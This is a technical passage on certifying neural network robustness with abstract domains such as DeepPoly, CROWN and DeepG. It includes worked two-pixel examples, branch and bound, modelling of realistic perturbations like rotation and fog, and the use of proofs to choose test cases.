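A zonotope bounds ReLU between two parallel lines, but a domain that lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes can fit ReLU more closely. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, a tool that stores one upper line, one lower line and an interval for each neuron. CROWN, a closely related method, uses the same kind of lines.

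For an input range [l, u] that includes both signs, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

ReLU curves upwards at its corner and is otherwise straight, so its graph never rises above this line. For the lower line, any slope λ from 0 to 1 is sound:

ReLU(x) ≥ λx

The line λx is never above ReLU(x), because λx is at most 0 when x is negative and at most x when x is positive. DeepPoly sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. This is 1 if the range of x extends further above zero than below, and 0 otherwise.

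For a range of [−0.3, 0.1], the area between DeepPoly's lines is 0.02, compared with 0.03 for the DeepZ band. DeepPoly's area is smaller than DeepZ's unless the range is symmetric about zero, in which case the two are equal. The range of h is symmetric, so DeepPoly has no advantage in this example.

To find the lower bound on the margin, the program works backwards through the network, replacing each ReLU with a line that bounds it, until only inputs remain. It uses the lower bounding line for terms with positive coefficients and the upper one for terms with negative coefficients.

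1. Start with m = 0.15 + ReLU(g) − ReLU(h).
2. The range of g is [0, 0.4], so ReLU(g) = g. The upper line for ReLU(h) is 0.2(h + 0.2)/0.4 = 0.5h + 0.1.
3. Therefore m ≥ 0.15 + g − 0.5h − 0.1 = 0.05 + g − 0.5h.
4. Replace g with a − b and h with a + b − 1. This gives m ≥ 0.55 + 0.5a − 1.5b.
5. The right-hand side is lowest at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, where it is 0.55 + 0.25 − 0.75 = 0.05.

This bound equals the zonotope's because only the upper side of ReLU(h) affects the minimum, and DeepZ's upper edge is also 0.5h + 0.1. Both bounds lose precision at h = 0, where the line is 0.1 above the true value.

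Working all the way back to the inputs can tighten the bounds in deeper networks. In an example from Singh and colleagues, x and y are between −1 and 1, and a later neuron adds ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x − y). Each ReLU can reach 2, so adding their intervals gives an upper bound of 4. Substituting their upper lines first gives 0.5(x + y) + 1 + 0.5(x − y) + 1 = x + 2. The y terms cancel, so the bound is 3, closer to the true maximum of 2.

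The exact enclosure of a ReLU would use both lower lines, 0 and x. DeepPoly keeps only one because the number of combinations doubles with each added ReLU. If a neuron adds the outputs of 20 such ReLUs, the sum has 2²⁰, or about a million, lower bounds. For the same reason, the older polyhedra domain, which can keep any number of linear conditions, becomes impractical for networks with thousands of neurons.

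### Adjusting the slopes

DeepPoly's least-area rule looks at one ReLU at a time, so it may not choose the best slope for the final margin. Suppose each pixel of the two-pixel network can change by 0.12. Then g is in [−0.04, 0.44], and both ReLUs need approximation. The upper line for ReLU(h) is 0.5h + 0.12. DeepPoly chooses a slope of 1 for the lower line of ReLU(g), which gives:

m ≥ 0.15 + g − 0.5h − 0.12 = 0.53 + 0.5a − 1.5b

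At a = 0.48 and b = 0.52 this is −0.01, so the result is undecided. With a slope of 0.5, the bound becomes:

m ≥ 0.15 + 0.5g − 0.5h − 0.12 = 0.53 − b

Now a cancels, and the bound is 0.01 at b = 0.52. The flatter line encloses the ReLU in a larger area but proves the property.

α-CROWN finds such slopes by taking gradient steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the optimised bounds are competitive with those from linear programming (an exact but slower way to minimise under linear conditions) and can be computed efficiently on graphics processors. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the optimiser doesn't have to find the best slopes.

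For the two-pixel network, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at 0.1 | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.05 | 0.0875 |
| Linear bounds, DeepPoly's slopes | 0.05 | 0.1167 |
| Zonotopes, DeepZ rule | 0.05 | 0.1175 |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Exact calculation | 0.15 | 0.175 |

Each limit is the change at which the method's lower bound reaches zero, so the proof holds for any smaller change. DeepZ slightly outperforms DeepPoly here because its slope for ReLU(g) happens to be closer to the best one. This result is weak evidence about large networks, where Singh and colleagues found DeepPoly more precise than earlier methods, including DeepZ.

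### Bounding the margin rather than the scores

A program could bound each class's score separately and check that the lowest possible correct score is above the highest possible wrong one. In the two-pixel network, the correct score is 0.15 + ReLU(g), which is at least 0.15, and the other score is ReLU(h), which is at most 0.2. This gives a lower bound of −0.05 on their difference, the same as the interval result. Comparing the separate bounds discards the information about shared pixels that the program would have tracked through the network.

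A better method treats the margin as one more neuron, a weighted sum with a weight of 1 for the correct score and −1 for the other, so that whatever the two scores share can cancel. In the example network from Singh and colleagues, the correct score is r + s + 1 and the other score is s, where r and s are the outputs of two ReLUs. DeepPoly puts the scores in [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, and comparing them separately gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin. But the margin simplifies to r + 1, and r can't be negative, so the margin is at least 1.

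With more than two classes, the program needs one difference for each wrong class, and all of them must be positive. The German traffic-sign benchmark has 43 classes, so each image needs 42 differences. They all use the same bounds for the hidden layers, so they add relatively little work.

### What each domain costs

Intervals need two numbers per neuron, and the calculation costs about as much as two ordinary runs of the network.

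The amount of computation a zonotope requires depends on its number of noise symbols. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels starts with 784 symbols if every pixel can change independently. Every ReLU whose input range includes both signs adds another. If a first layer has 300 such ReLUs, each value in the next layer may have 1,084 coefficients. A weight then multiplies over a thousand numbers instead of the one it multiplies in an ordinary run. DeepZ's ReLU rule itself is fast, since its running time grows only in proportion to the number of symbols.

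Tracing one neuron's linear bounds back to the input takes a number of operations proportional to n²L, where n is the width of the widest layer and L is the number of layers. For a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is up to about 10 million operations for one neuron and 100 billion for all of them, compared with about 10 million multiplications for an ordinary run of the network. The bounds for different neurons in a layer don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel.

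To reduce this computation, Singh and colleagues suggest tracing only some neurons all the way back, or stopping after a few layers and using the intervals already stored there. Both options remain sound but give looser bounds. Engineers can also try intervals first and use the slower domains only on the base inputs that remain undecided.

### Smooth activations, softmax and attention

ReLU isn't the only operation that needs a transformer. The logistic function and tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, both have an S shape. They are steepest in the middle, so their smallest slope over a range [l, u] is always at one of the ends. Call it λ. The curve rises at least as fast as a line of slope λ, which gives two bounds:

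f(l) + λ(x − l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u) − λ(u − x)

These are the edges of the DeepZ band. For the logistic function between −1 and 1, λ is about 0.197 and the band is about 0.07 high, compared with 0.46 for an interval.

For max pooling, DeepPoly is exact when one input is certain to be the largest. Otherwise, it bounds the output from below by the input with the highest lower bound, and from above by a constant equal to the highest upper bound of any input.

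A softmax at the end of a classifier needs no abstract transformer, because the program can bound the margin before the softmax is applied. But transformer networks, the kind used in most language models (unrelated to abstract transformers), also use softmax inside their attention layers. Attention compares pieces of the input by multiplying pairs of numbers, turns the resulting scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average other values.

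Each softmax weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. A weight is therefore lowest when its own score is at the lower end of its range and all other scores are at their upper ends. If one score is in [1, 2] and another is in [0, 1], the first weight is between 0.50 and 0.88 and the second is between 0.12 and 0.50. These ranges don't preserve the constraint that the weights add up to 1, since their upper ends add up to 1.38. Linear bounds on softmax can preserve part of that constraint.

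The products need bounds too, because both factors can vary. If x is at least l and y is at least k, then (x − l)(y − k) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear lower bound:

xy ≥ kx + ly − lk

The upper ends of the ranges give similar bounds. For x in [1, 3] and y in [2, 4], a lower bound on xy is 2x + y − 2. It is exact at (1, 2), but at (3, 4) it gives 8 when the true product is 12. An attention layer multiplies uncertain values both before and after the softmax, so its bounds can loosen quickly.

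### Splitting the input region

When a bound is too loose to prove a property over a region, a program can split the region into pieces and analyse each one separately, because the approximations are usually tighter on smaller pieces. If the program proves the property for every piece, the property holds for the whole region.

In the two-pixel example with a limit of 0.1, one cut at a = 0.6 is enough for plain intervals:

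| | a from 0.5 to 0.6 | a from 0.6 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| b | [0.3, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.5] |
| g | [0, 0.3] | [0.1, 0.4] |
| h | [−0.2, 0.1] | [−0.1, 0.2] |
| ReLU(g) | [0, 0.3] | [0.1, 0.4] |
| ReLU(h) | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.2] |
| Lower bound on m | 0.15 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.15 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.05 |

Both bounds are positive, so the property holds. The cut works because the earlier interval calculation combined a = 0.5 with a = 0.7, and neither half contains both values. The bound rises to 0.10 with four equal pieces and to 0.14 with twenty.

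The position of the cut matters. If the program cuts b at 0.4 instead, g can still be as low as 0 and h as high as 0.2 in the upper part, so the bound there stays at −0.05 even though the program has doubled the work.

Anderson and colleagues built Charon, a tool that learns where to split an input region. Charon first runs a gradient search for an input with a negative margin. If the search fails, a policy trained on other verification problems uses the lowest-margin input found to choose an abstract domain for the proof. If the proof also fails, the policy chooses how to split the region, and Charon repeats the process on each part. Splitting also helps the search, because a gradient method is less likely to get stuck in a small region. In the researchers' tests, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, two earlier tools.

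Cutting input ranges suits networks with few inputs, such as a controller that reads five sensors. For a 28 by 28 image, cutting every pixel's range once would create 2^784 pieces. If the perturbation has only a few parameters, as rotation does, the program can cut the parameters' ranges instead, such as the range of the angle.

### Branch and bound

For images with many free pixels, it often helps more to split on a neuron. The DeepZ and DeepPoly approximations lose precision only at ReLUs whose input can have either sign. A program can consider the two signs separately, and in each case that ReLU becomes exact. For the two-pixel network with a limit of 0.1, splitting on h gives:

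- If h ≤ 0, then ReLU(h) = 0 and m = 0.15 + g, which is at least 0.15.
- If h ≥ 0, then ReLU(h) = h and m = 0.15 + g − h = 1.15 − 2b, which is also at least 0.15.

One split produces the exact minimum and raises the proved limit to its exact value of 0.175. For larger changes, g can become negative, but ReLU(g) is always at least 0 and at least g. The margin is therefore at least 0.15 in the first case and at least 1.15 − 2b in the second, and the second bound is positive when b is below 0.575.

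Branch and bound repeats this procedure for as long as necessary:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the current piece. If it is positive, the piece is proved and the program removes it from the list.
2. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the piece. If one has a margin of zero or less, local robustness fails, and the program reports that input.
3. If neither happens, split the piece on an input or a neuron and add both parts to the list.
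4. Stop when the list is empty, which proves the whole region, or when time runs out, which leaves the result undecided.

According to Akinwande and colleagues, the leading verification programs combine branch and bound with linear bounds and process many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors.

Splitting a neuron doesn't always improve the bound by itself, because linear bounds normally cover every input in the original box, including inputs outside the current case. Suppose the current case is a + b ≤ 1 and the goal is a lower bound on 1.05 − a − b. Over the whole box, a + b can reach 1.2, so the bound is −0.15. The true minimum in this case is 0.05, but a method based only on the box can't use the constraint.

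β-CROWN solves this by adding a multiple of the assumption to the expression. Because a + b − 1 is zero or negative in this case, adding β(a + b − 1) with β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression or leave it unchanged. A lower bound on the new expression is therefore also a lower bound on the old one. With β = 1, the pixels cancel and the bound is 0.05. β-CROWN adjusts these multipliers together with the slopes of the ReLU lines, and any β that isn't negative keeps the bound sound.

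For a ReLU network, splitting on neurons can make the method complete. Once the program has fixed the sign of every ReLU input in a piece, the network is linear on that piece, and linear programming can find the exact minimum of the margin. The number of pieces is finite but can double with every split, so thirty ReLUs with undecided signs could require about a billion pieces. In practice, the bounds are often tight enough to prove the property on a piece before the program has split on every undecided ReLU, so starting with tighter bounds can save a lot of work.

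## Describing realistic perturbations as input regions

So far, the proofs have let the two pixels change independently. A brighter lamp changes both together. A region containing only these joint changes is smaller, and robustness over it can be easier to prove.

### Brightness as one shared parameter

Let s be the amount added to both pixels, so that a = 0.6 + s and b = 0.4 + s, with s between −e and e. DeepPoly's linear bounds then give:

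1. a − b = 0.2, because s cancels. The first ReLU therefore equals 0.2.
2. a + b − 1 = 2s, which ranges from −2e to 2e.
3. The upper line for the second ReLU is half its input plus e, which equals s + e.
4. The margin is at least 0.15 + 0.2 − (s + e) = 0.35 − s − e. This is lowest at s = e, where it equals 0.35 − 2e.

The bound is positive for every e below 0.175, which is the exact limit. When the same method treats the pixels as independent, the bound is positive only up to about 0.117. The exact limit is 0.175 for both regions, so the difference comes entirely from looser bounds. Treating the pixels as independent allows a to get darker while b gets brighter, which makes a − b uncertain.

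The reduction in parameters is greater in a real image. A colour crop of 48 by 48 pixels has 6,912 values, which all vary separately in a region of independent changes, while a brightness region has only one parameter.

The region should also account for clipping and rounding in the image format. Values below 0 are clipped to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) reproduces exactly. Saving an image with 256 levels can change each value by up to 1/510, or about 0.002, so a stored test image can lie just outside a region that doesn't allow for this rounding.

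### Contrast, fog and blur

The base image is fixed during a proof, so its pixel values x and their mean m are constants, and the contrast formula x′ = m + c(x − m) is linear in c. The two-pixel image has a mean of 0.5, which gives a = 0.5 + 0.1c and b = 0.5 − 0.1c. The second ReLU stays at zero and the margin is 0.15 + 0.2c, so the network classifies the image correctly at every contrast from 1 down to 0. At c = 0 the image is a uniform grey that no person could classify, so the specification must still set a lower limit on c.

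Fog changes a pixel's value from x to xt + A(1 − t), where t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera and A is the brightness of the fog. If A is fixed, this formula is linear in t. For a sign 50 metres away, a proof for every t from 0.37 to 1 covers every visibility of 150 metres or more. If A also varies, the formula contains a product of two unknowns, A and t. Replacing A(1 − t) with a new parameter q makes it linear again, and limits of 0.7 and 0.9 on A become the linear conditions 0.7(1 − t) ≤ q ≤ 0.9(1 − t).

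A blurred image is linear in the kernel weights. For a horizontal smear of length L between 1 and 3 pixels, the centre weight is 1/L and each neighbour's weight is (1 − 1/L)/2. These weights are nonlinear in L but linear in r = 1/L. For example, a pixel of 0.9 with neighbours of 0.1 and 0.5 becomes 0.3 + 0.6r. Smears of up to 2.1 pixels correspond to r between 0.48 and 1, so this pixel varies between 0.59 and 0.9, and all the other pixels depend on the same r. Smears longer than 3 pixels reach more neighbours and need a second region.

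Some smooth perturbations remain nonlinear. As exposure increases, stored brightness rises along a curve that gradually flattens. A straight line between the ends of the curve bounds it from below, and a tangent bounds it from above. The weights of a Gaussian blur also depend nonlinearly on its width and need similar bounds.

### Putting the perturbation in front of the network

Once a perturbation is written as a formula, engineers can add it to the network as extra layers. The enlarged network takes the perturbation's parameters as input and treats the base image as a constant. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach as Semantify-NN. It works with existing proof tools as long as they can bound the operations in the new layers.

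ReLUs alone can express many colour changes. For example, as the hue moves around the colour wheel, the amount of red falls in a straight line, stays at its minimum, rises in a straight line and stays at its maximum. A sum of four ReLUs and a constant reproduces this path exactly.

The researchers compared the layers with a simpler method, which finds the range of each pixel and then lets all pixels vary independently within their ranges. These are average proved limits for a network trained on the German traffic signs. The last column gives the average strength at which a grid search found a failure:

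| Change | Independent pixels | Perturbation layer | Layer, with the range split | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (full circle = 6) | 0.091 | 0.771 | 2.310 | 2.388 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

With splitting, the largest perturbations proved safe are close to the smallest ones found to cause failures, so little remains undecided. However, the researchers tested each image against only one randomly chosen wrong class, and the limits could be lower if they covered all 42 wrong classes.

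A large proved limit can also be undesirable. The hue limit of 2.31 corresponds to about 139 degrees, enough to turn a red border green. A network that gives the same answer across that whole range probably makes little use of colour, even though a sign's colour carries meaning.

Some perturbations need no bounds because the network can be run on every case. For example, an image has a finite number of whole-pixel shifts, and a patch of fixed appearance has a finite number of positions and sizes. Mohapatra and colleagues ran all of these cases on the traffic-sign network, which took 0.39 seconds for shifts and 0.14 seconds for patches. This is a complete proof for those cases, but it does not cover a shift of half a pixel.

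### Why rotation is harder

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the region produced by simple changes in pixel brightness can be written directly as linear constraints, while the region produced by geometric changes cannot. In a rotation, for example, each new pixel takes its value from a point in the old image. As the angle changes, that point moves along an arc and the interpolation weights change. The pixel's value is therefore a curved function of the angle, with corners where the point passes from one group of pixels to the next.

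Curved regions cause a problem that better bounds alone can't solve. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass of a linear-bound method verifies a set of images, it also verifies every weighted average of them. The average of a 1 tilted far left and a 1 tilted far right looks like a faint X. No rotation produces that image, but a single pass over the whole range has to prove the network labels it as a 1. The program therefore has to cut the angle range into pieces small enough that such averages still look like the digit.

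Singh and colleagues did this with DeepPoly for one image of a handwritten 3. They first let each pixel change by up to 0.001, and then rotated the image by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. For each piece of the range, they ran interval arithmetic through the rotation program to find the lowest and highest value of every pixel. They made four attempts:

| Pieces for the network proof | Smaller parts within each piece | Result | Total time |
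|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | undecided | 2.4 seconds |
| 1 | 10,000 | undecided | 24 seconds |
| 220 | 1 | undecided | 5 min 52 s |
| 220 | 300 | proved | 7 min 59 s |

The second attempt computed the pixel ranges quite accurately but combined them into one box, which contained far too many images that were not rotations of the 3. The third split the rotation into half-degree pieces, but the bounds from interval arithmetic were too loose even on those. The successful attempt computed pixel ranges for 300 parts of each piece, merged them into one box per piece, and ran DeepPoly once on each box.

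### Fitting lines to sampled rotations

A box for half a degree still treats the pixels as independent. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the dependence on the angle. Their tool, DeepG, gives each pixel a lower and an upper line, both functions of the same angle, and passes these to DeepPoly. It finds the lines in three steps, which the researchers illustrate with one pixel of a digit that rotates by an angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians):

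1. Sample some angles and fit a line below the sampled values. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line that stays below these points with the smallest average gap is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
2. Bound how far the line rises above the true curve between the samples. This line is clearly wrong at φ = 0, where it gives 1.07 although no pixel can exceed 1. The program finds a largest error of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
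3. Lower the line by the error and the tolerance together. The result, 0.97 − 0.9φ, is below the true value at every angle in the range.

The second step makes the method sound. DeepG computes a limit on how fast the gap between the line and the curve can change. If that limit is 2 per radian, the gap anywhere in an interval of width w is at most its value at the centre plus 2 × w/2. This adds 0.785 for the whole range, which is too large to be useful, but only about 0.02 for each of 40 equal pieces. DeepG repeatedly splits the piece that could contain the largest error until it reaches the tolerance.

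Treating the whole transformation as one function also avoids losing precision at each operation. Balunović and colleagues built DeepPoly rules for the separate additions and multiplications. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, this approach proved robustness for 14% of images, compared with 90% for DeepG, which treats the transformation as one function.

The main results, as percentages of the images that each network classified correctly before any change, were:

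| Images and changes | Failure found by 100 random tests | Proved with pixel intervals | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| MNIST, scaling and contrast 5%, rotation 5°, brightness 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2°, shearing 2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

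For CIFAR-10 rotation, only 1.4% of the images remain undecided. For MNIST with four parameters, the random tests found no failures and DeepG proved only about a third of the images robust, so most remain undecided. These percentages exclude images that the network misclassified before perturbation. In a later rerun of the CIFAR-10 rotation test, the network classified 74 of the 100 base images correctly and DeepG proved 65 of those robust, so certified accuracy was 65%.

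Training mattered as much as the choice of region. For the two-pixel shifts on MNIST, DeepG verified 12% of images for a network with standard training and 46.5% for one trained on shifted images. Adding training against PGD noise raised this to 77%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. According to the researchers, the slack between the lines and the true pixel values acts like noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to verify.

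DeepG also handled a network of 312,000 neurons on CIFAR-10, where it proved 91.1% of the correctly classified images robust to rotations of up to 2 degrees. Computing the lines took about 25 seconds per image on average and the network proof took 528 seconds, so computing the region faster would have saved little time.

Laser scanners record objects as sets of points in space instead of pixels. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) extends DeepG to this kind of data and covers rotation, shearing, tapering and twisting. These transformations move each point independently of the others, so the program can apply them to one point at a time.

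### Faster geometric proofs

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bounds made of several straight sections, which can follow a curved pixel value more closely than a single line can. In *Certified geometric robustness* (April 2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA instead use single lines, but find them with much less computation. They call their method Super-DeepG and plan to use it for networks that find runways during landing.

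Super-DeepG replaces both slow steps of DeepG. To find the best line under a set of sampled points, it computes the best slope through each point and keeps the best resulting line, without a general optimiser. This works because the best line must touch at least one point, or it could be moved up. Super-DeepG then checks the error on a fixed grid of small pieces instead of choosing the next piece step by step. A graphics processor can do both steps for all pixels at once.

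For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, split into 1-degree pieces, DeepG and Super-DeepG both proved 98 of 100 images robust. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, both proved 65 images robust, in 2,390 and 7.6 seconds respectively. The new formulas account for only part of the 526-fold speed-up on MNIST, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor that was also slower than the one in its original tests.

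Super-DeepG's speed makes smaller pieces practical. With 6-degree pieces, it verified 86 of the MNIST images, compared with the piecewise method's published result of 91. With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG's single lines verified all 98 images that the network had classified correctly, in less time than the piecewise method took to verify 91.

Larger images are still difficult. Even on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, Super-DeepG proved that a network with no special training for rotation was robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees on only 18 of 100 images, taking 3.7 seconds per image. Cohen and colleagues leave object detection, which runway finding requires, to future work.

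With their rotation layer alone, Mohapatra and colleagues could prove robustness on the traffic-sign network only up to an average of 0.041 degrees. They then split the range into half-degree intervals and each interval into 100 parts. To save time, they computed each neuron's range separately for every part, merged the ranges and built one shared set of lines. Splitting raised the average proved limit to 31.5 degrees, while a grid search found failures at 33.4 degrees on average. Their layer weights neighbouring pixels by distance, whereas DeepG uses bilinear interpolation. A proof for one type of interpolation doesn't cover images made with the other, so engineers should use the same interpolation in the proof as in the test set.

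### Speech and sensor readings

Some signal perturbations have simple regions. Speech with background noise, s + an, is linear in the loudness factor a if the noise recording n is fixed. A sensor drift of dt after t days is linear in the daily drift d.

Mains interference at a fixed frequency f can be written as a linear function of two parameters, even though its phase φ is inside a sine. The wave A sin(2πft + φ) equals p sin(2πft) + q cos(2πft), where p = A cos φ and q = A sin φ. All waves up to a maximum amplitude A form a disc in p and q. A tool that accepts only a separate range for each parameter can use the square around the disc, although its corners include waves 41% above the maximum amplitude.

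Proof methods for sequences often use less realistic regions. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) studies networks that read a sequence one step at a time, and lets the input at every step change independently within a limit. For the freezer thermometer that drifts by up to 0.01 °C per day, such a region would need to allow each reading an error of ±0.9 °C to cover 90 days of drift in either direction. It would then include errors that jump by 1.8 °C from one reading to the next, which slow drift can't produce.

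### Replacing words

A language network turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. If a specification permits three words at one position, the simplest region is the smallest box around their three embeddings. Suppose the three embeddings begin with (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6). The box also contains points that begin with (0.2, 0.1), although none of the three words' embeddings do.

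Linear bounds can avoid part of this loss. Once a program has a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the embeddings, each position contributes a separate term, and the program can take the lowest term among the permitted words. Suppose the bound for a restaurant review is 0.2 plus these terms:

- "quick" 0.3, "fast" 0.2 or "speedy" −0.1
- "good" 0.4, "nice" 0.3 or "decent" 0.1

The lowest total is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the label is right for all nine versions. If only one word may change, the largest drop is 0.4, from "quick" to "speedy", and the bound is 0.5. For ten positions with three words each, the program compares 30 terms instead of running the network on 59,049 sentences. It still has to compute the bound over a region that contains all of those sentences, and that step can lose precision.

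DeepT, a tool from 2021, extends zonotopes to transformer networks with rules for the products and softmax in attention layers. It can also bound the Euclidean norm of a group of noise symbols, which suits small changes to a whole embedding. DeepT can prove that a classifier's answer stays the same under every combination of permitted synonyms, but the transformers in its tests were tiny compared with current language models. Long generated answers are also hard to verify, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, so a proof would have to cover every possible continuation.

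Typing errors fit this kind of region poorly because a misspelt word may break into more tokens than the original, which moves all later tokens to new positions. Evaluators can instead list the misspellings. If a sentence has 100 letters and each key has about five neighbours, there are about 500 versions with one wrong letter, and running the network on all of them shows whether any of them changes its prediction. With two wrong letters, there are about 124,000 versions.

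### Regions from a trained generator

When nobody can write a change as a formula, a network can learn the region from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start with pairs of images, such as the same room under two lamps. They train a generator g that takes the base image x and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered image. The region is the set of all images g(z, x) for which the norm of z is at most ε.

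A proof over this region covers every image the generator can produce within the limit. It covers a real photograph only if the photograph is in the region, so Wong and Kolter measure the distance from each real altered image to the closest image the generator can produce. They prove that this distance becomes small when training succeeds well enough, but acknowledge that real generators may not reach the theoretical limit.

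The average error was 0.005 for common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and 0.006 for changes of lighting. If this is a mean squared difference between pixel values from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 means pixels typically differ by about 18 of the 255 levels, more than twice the usual limit in tests with adversarial noise. A proof over the generated images alone therefore can't guarantee the network's answer for the real ones.

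Engineers can widen the region to allow for this error, which loosens the bounds, and then check it on new pairs. If 300 independent real photographs all fall inside the widened region, then by the rule of three the share outside it is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The mathematical part of the guarantee then covers every image in the region, and the statistical part estimates what share of real photographs the region contains. Increasing ε can include more real photographs, but it may also include images that no longer show the object, so people still need to inspect samples.

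The generator is itself a deep network, and bounds loosen as they pass through it. Wong and Kolter also use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote over the predictions. This avoids layer-by-layer bounds, but the guarantee applies to the voting classifier and holds only with high probability. Cohen and colleagues exclude the technique because they want deterministic guarantees for aircraft.

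### Perturbations without a faithful region

Sensor noise has a simple formula, but no input region describes it usefully. A normal distribution is unbounded, so any finite region leaves some noise out. The chance that the noise stays within three standard deviations for all 6,912 values of the colour crop is less than one in 100 million. A region containing 99% of noisy images needs a limit of about 4.8 standard deviations per value. With the sign specification's σ of 0.04, that is 49 brightness levels, far more than current methods can usually prove robustness against. Most of that region consists of patterns that real noise would almost never produce.

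A box for atmospheric turbulence also includes unrealistic distortions. If every pixel can take its value from a point less than one pixel away, its new value lies between the lowest and highest values in the surrounding 3 by 3 block. A box with these ranges is sound, but it lets neighbouring pixels move in unrelated directions, whereas real distortion varies smoothly.

JPEG compression of one fixed image is easy to cover because an evaluator can run every quality setting. Compression after fog is harder because JPEG rounds the strength of each wave in the image (its DCT coefficient), and a tiny change in the fog can push a strength across a rounding boundary, changing the rounded value by a full step. A sound region can allow each strength to move by half a step in either direction, but with a step size of 80, that is a range of ±40 for each strength.

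For dirt or a sticker of unknown appearance, every covered pixel can take any value. An 18 by 18 pixel square on a 48 by 48 crop stays within the specification's 15% limit and has 961 possible positions. Each position needs its own proof, in which 972 colour values vary over their full range.

An input region can represent snow or rain faithfully only for one random pattern at a time. If the positions of the flakes or drops are fixed, their brightness can be a linear parameter, but a different random seed changes the positions and requires another proof. Proving robustness for 50 patterns therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a new one.

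## Using proved bounds to choose test cases

For perturbations with a usable input region, such as tilt, fog and exposure, engineers can attempt a proof before deciding where to run more tests. Each attempt covers one case, which is one base input with one perturbation up to a stated strength. For example, a sign photograph with its contrast reduced by fog to as little as 37% is one case, and the same photograph tilted by up to 10 degrees is another.

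### Sorting cases into proved, failed and undecided

The combined procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base input. If the answer is already wrong, record the error and stop, because no region around this input can be robust.
2. Search the region for an input on which the network errs. If the search finds one, the case has failed.
3. If the search finds nothing, compute a lower bound on the margin, starting with the fastest method. If the bound is positive, the case is proved.
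4. If neither step succeeds, the case is undecided. Split the region or a neuron, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each piece until time runs out.

It usually saves time to search first, because no proof can succeed on a region that contains a failing input.

Once a case is proved for a network, engineers don't need to test more samples of it on that network. If a proof covers every contrast from 37% to 100%, a thousand more fog images in that range would all pass. The engineers should still keep the stored fog images, because the next network may fail on them. Running a few of them is also a quick way to check the proof. A failure would mean the verifier has a bug or the region doesn't match the code that made the images.

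When a case fails, engineers add the failing input to the test set, along with the parameter values that produced it, such as a tilt of 7.3 degrees. They should save the image in its final format and run the network on that file, since rounding can undo a failure that depends on very small changes.

Recording undecided cases separately can also reveal more failures, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* shows with individual input values. A program lets more and more of the values vary and checks whether the network's answer can change. An older method treats a timeout as a counterexample. In an example with nine values, it lists the sixth, seventh and ninth as important, although it found a counterexample only for the sixth. The newer method puts timeouts in a separate group and lets those values keep varying. It finds counterexamples for the sixth, eighth and ninth values,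 leaving only the seventh undecided. On a traffic sign, this kind of analysis could suggest where a sticker would most disrupt the network's classification.

### Finding the proved limit by bisection

A program can find the proved limit by bisection. It keeps one strength that it has proved and a higher one that it hasn't, and repeatedly tests the midpoint. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives two stopping rules, a maximum number of steps and a small enough gap between the two strengths.

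For the two-pixel network, suppose the program uses linear bounds with DeepPoly's slopes and searches between 0 and 0.2. It proves robustness at 0.1, fails at 0.15 and 0.125, succeeds at 0.1125, fails at 0.11875 and succeeds at 0.115625. After six attempts, it has narrowed the limit to between about 0.116 and 0.119. The exact limit for this method is 0.35/3, or about 0.117.

A second bisection can use a search to look for the smallest strength at which the network fails. Together, the two give the following results:

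| Change allowed to each pixel | Intervals | Linear bounds | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0875 | proved | proved | no failure exists |
| 0.0875 to just below 0.117 | undecided | proved | no failure exists |
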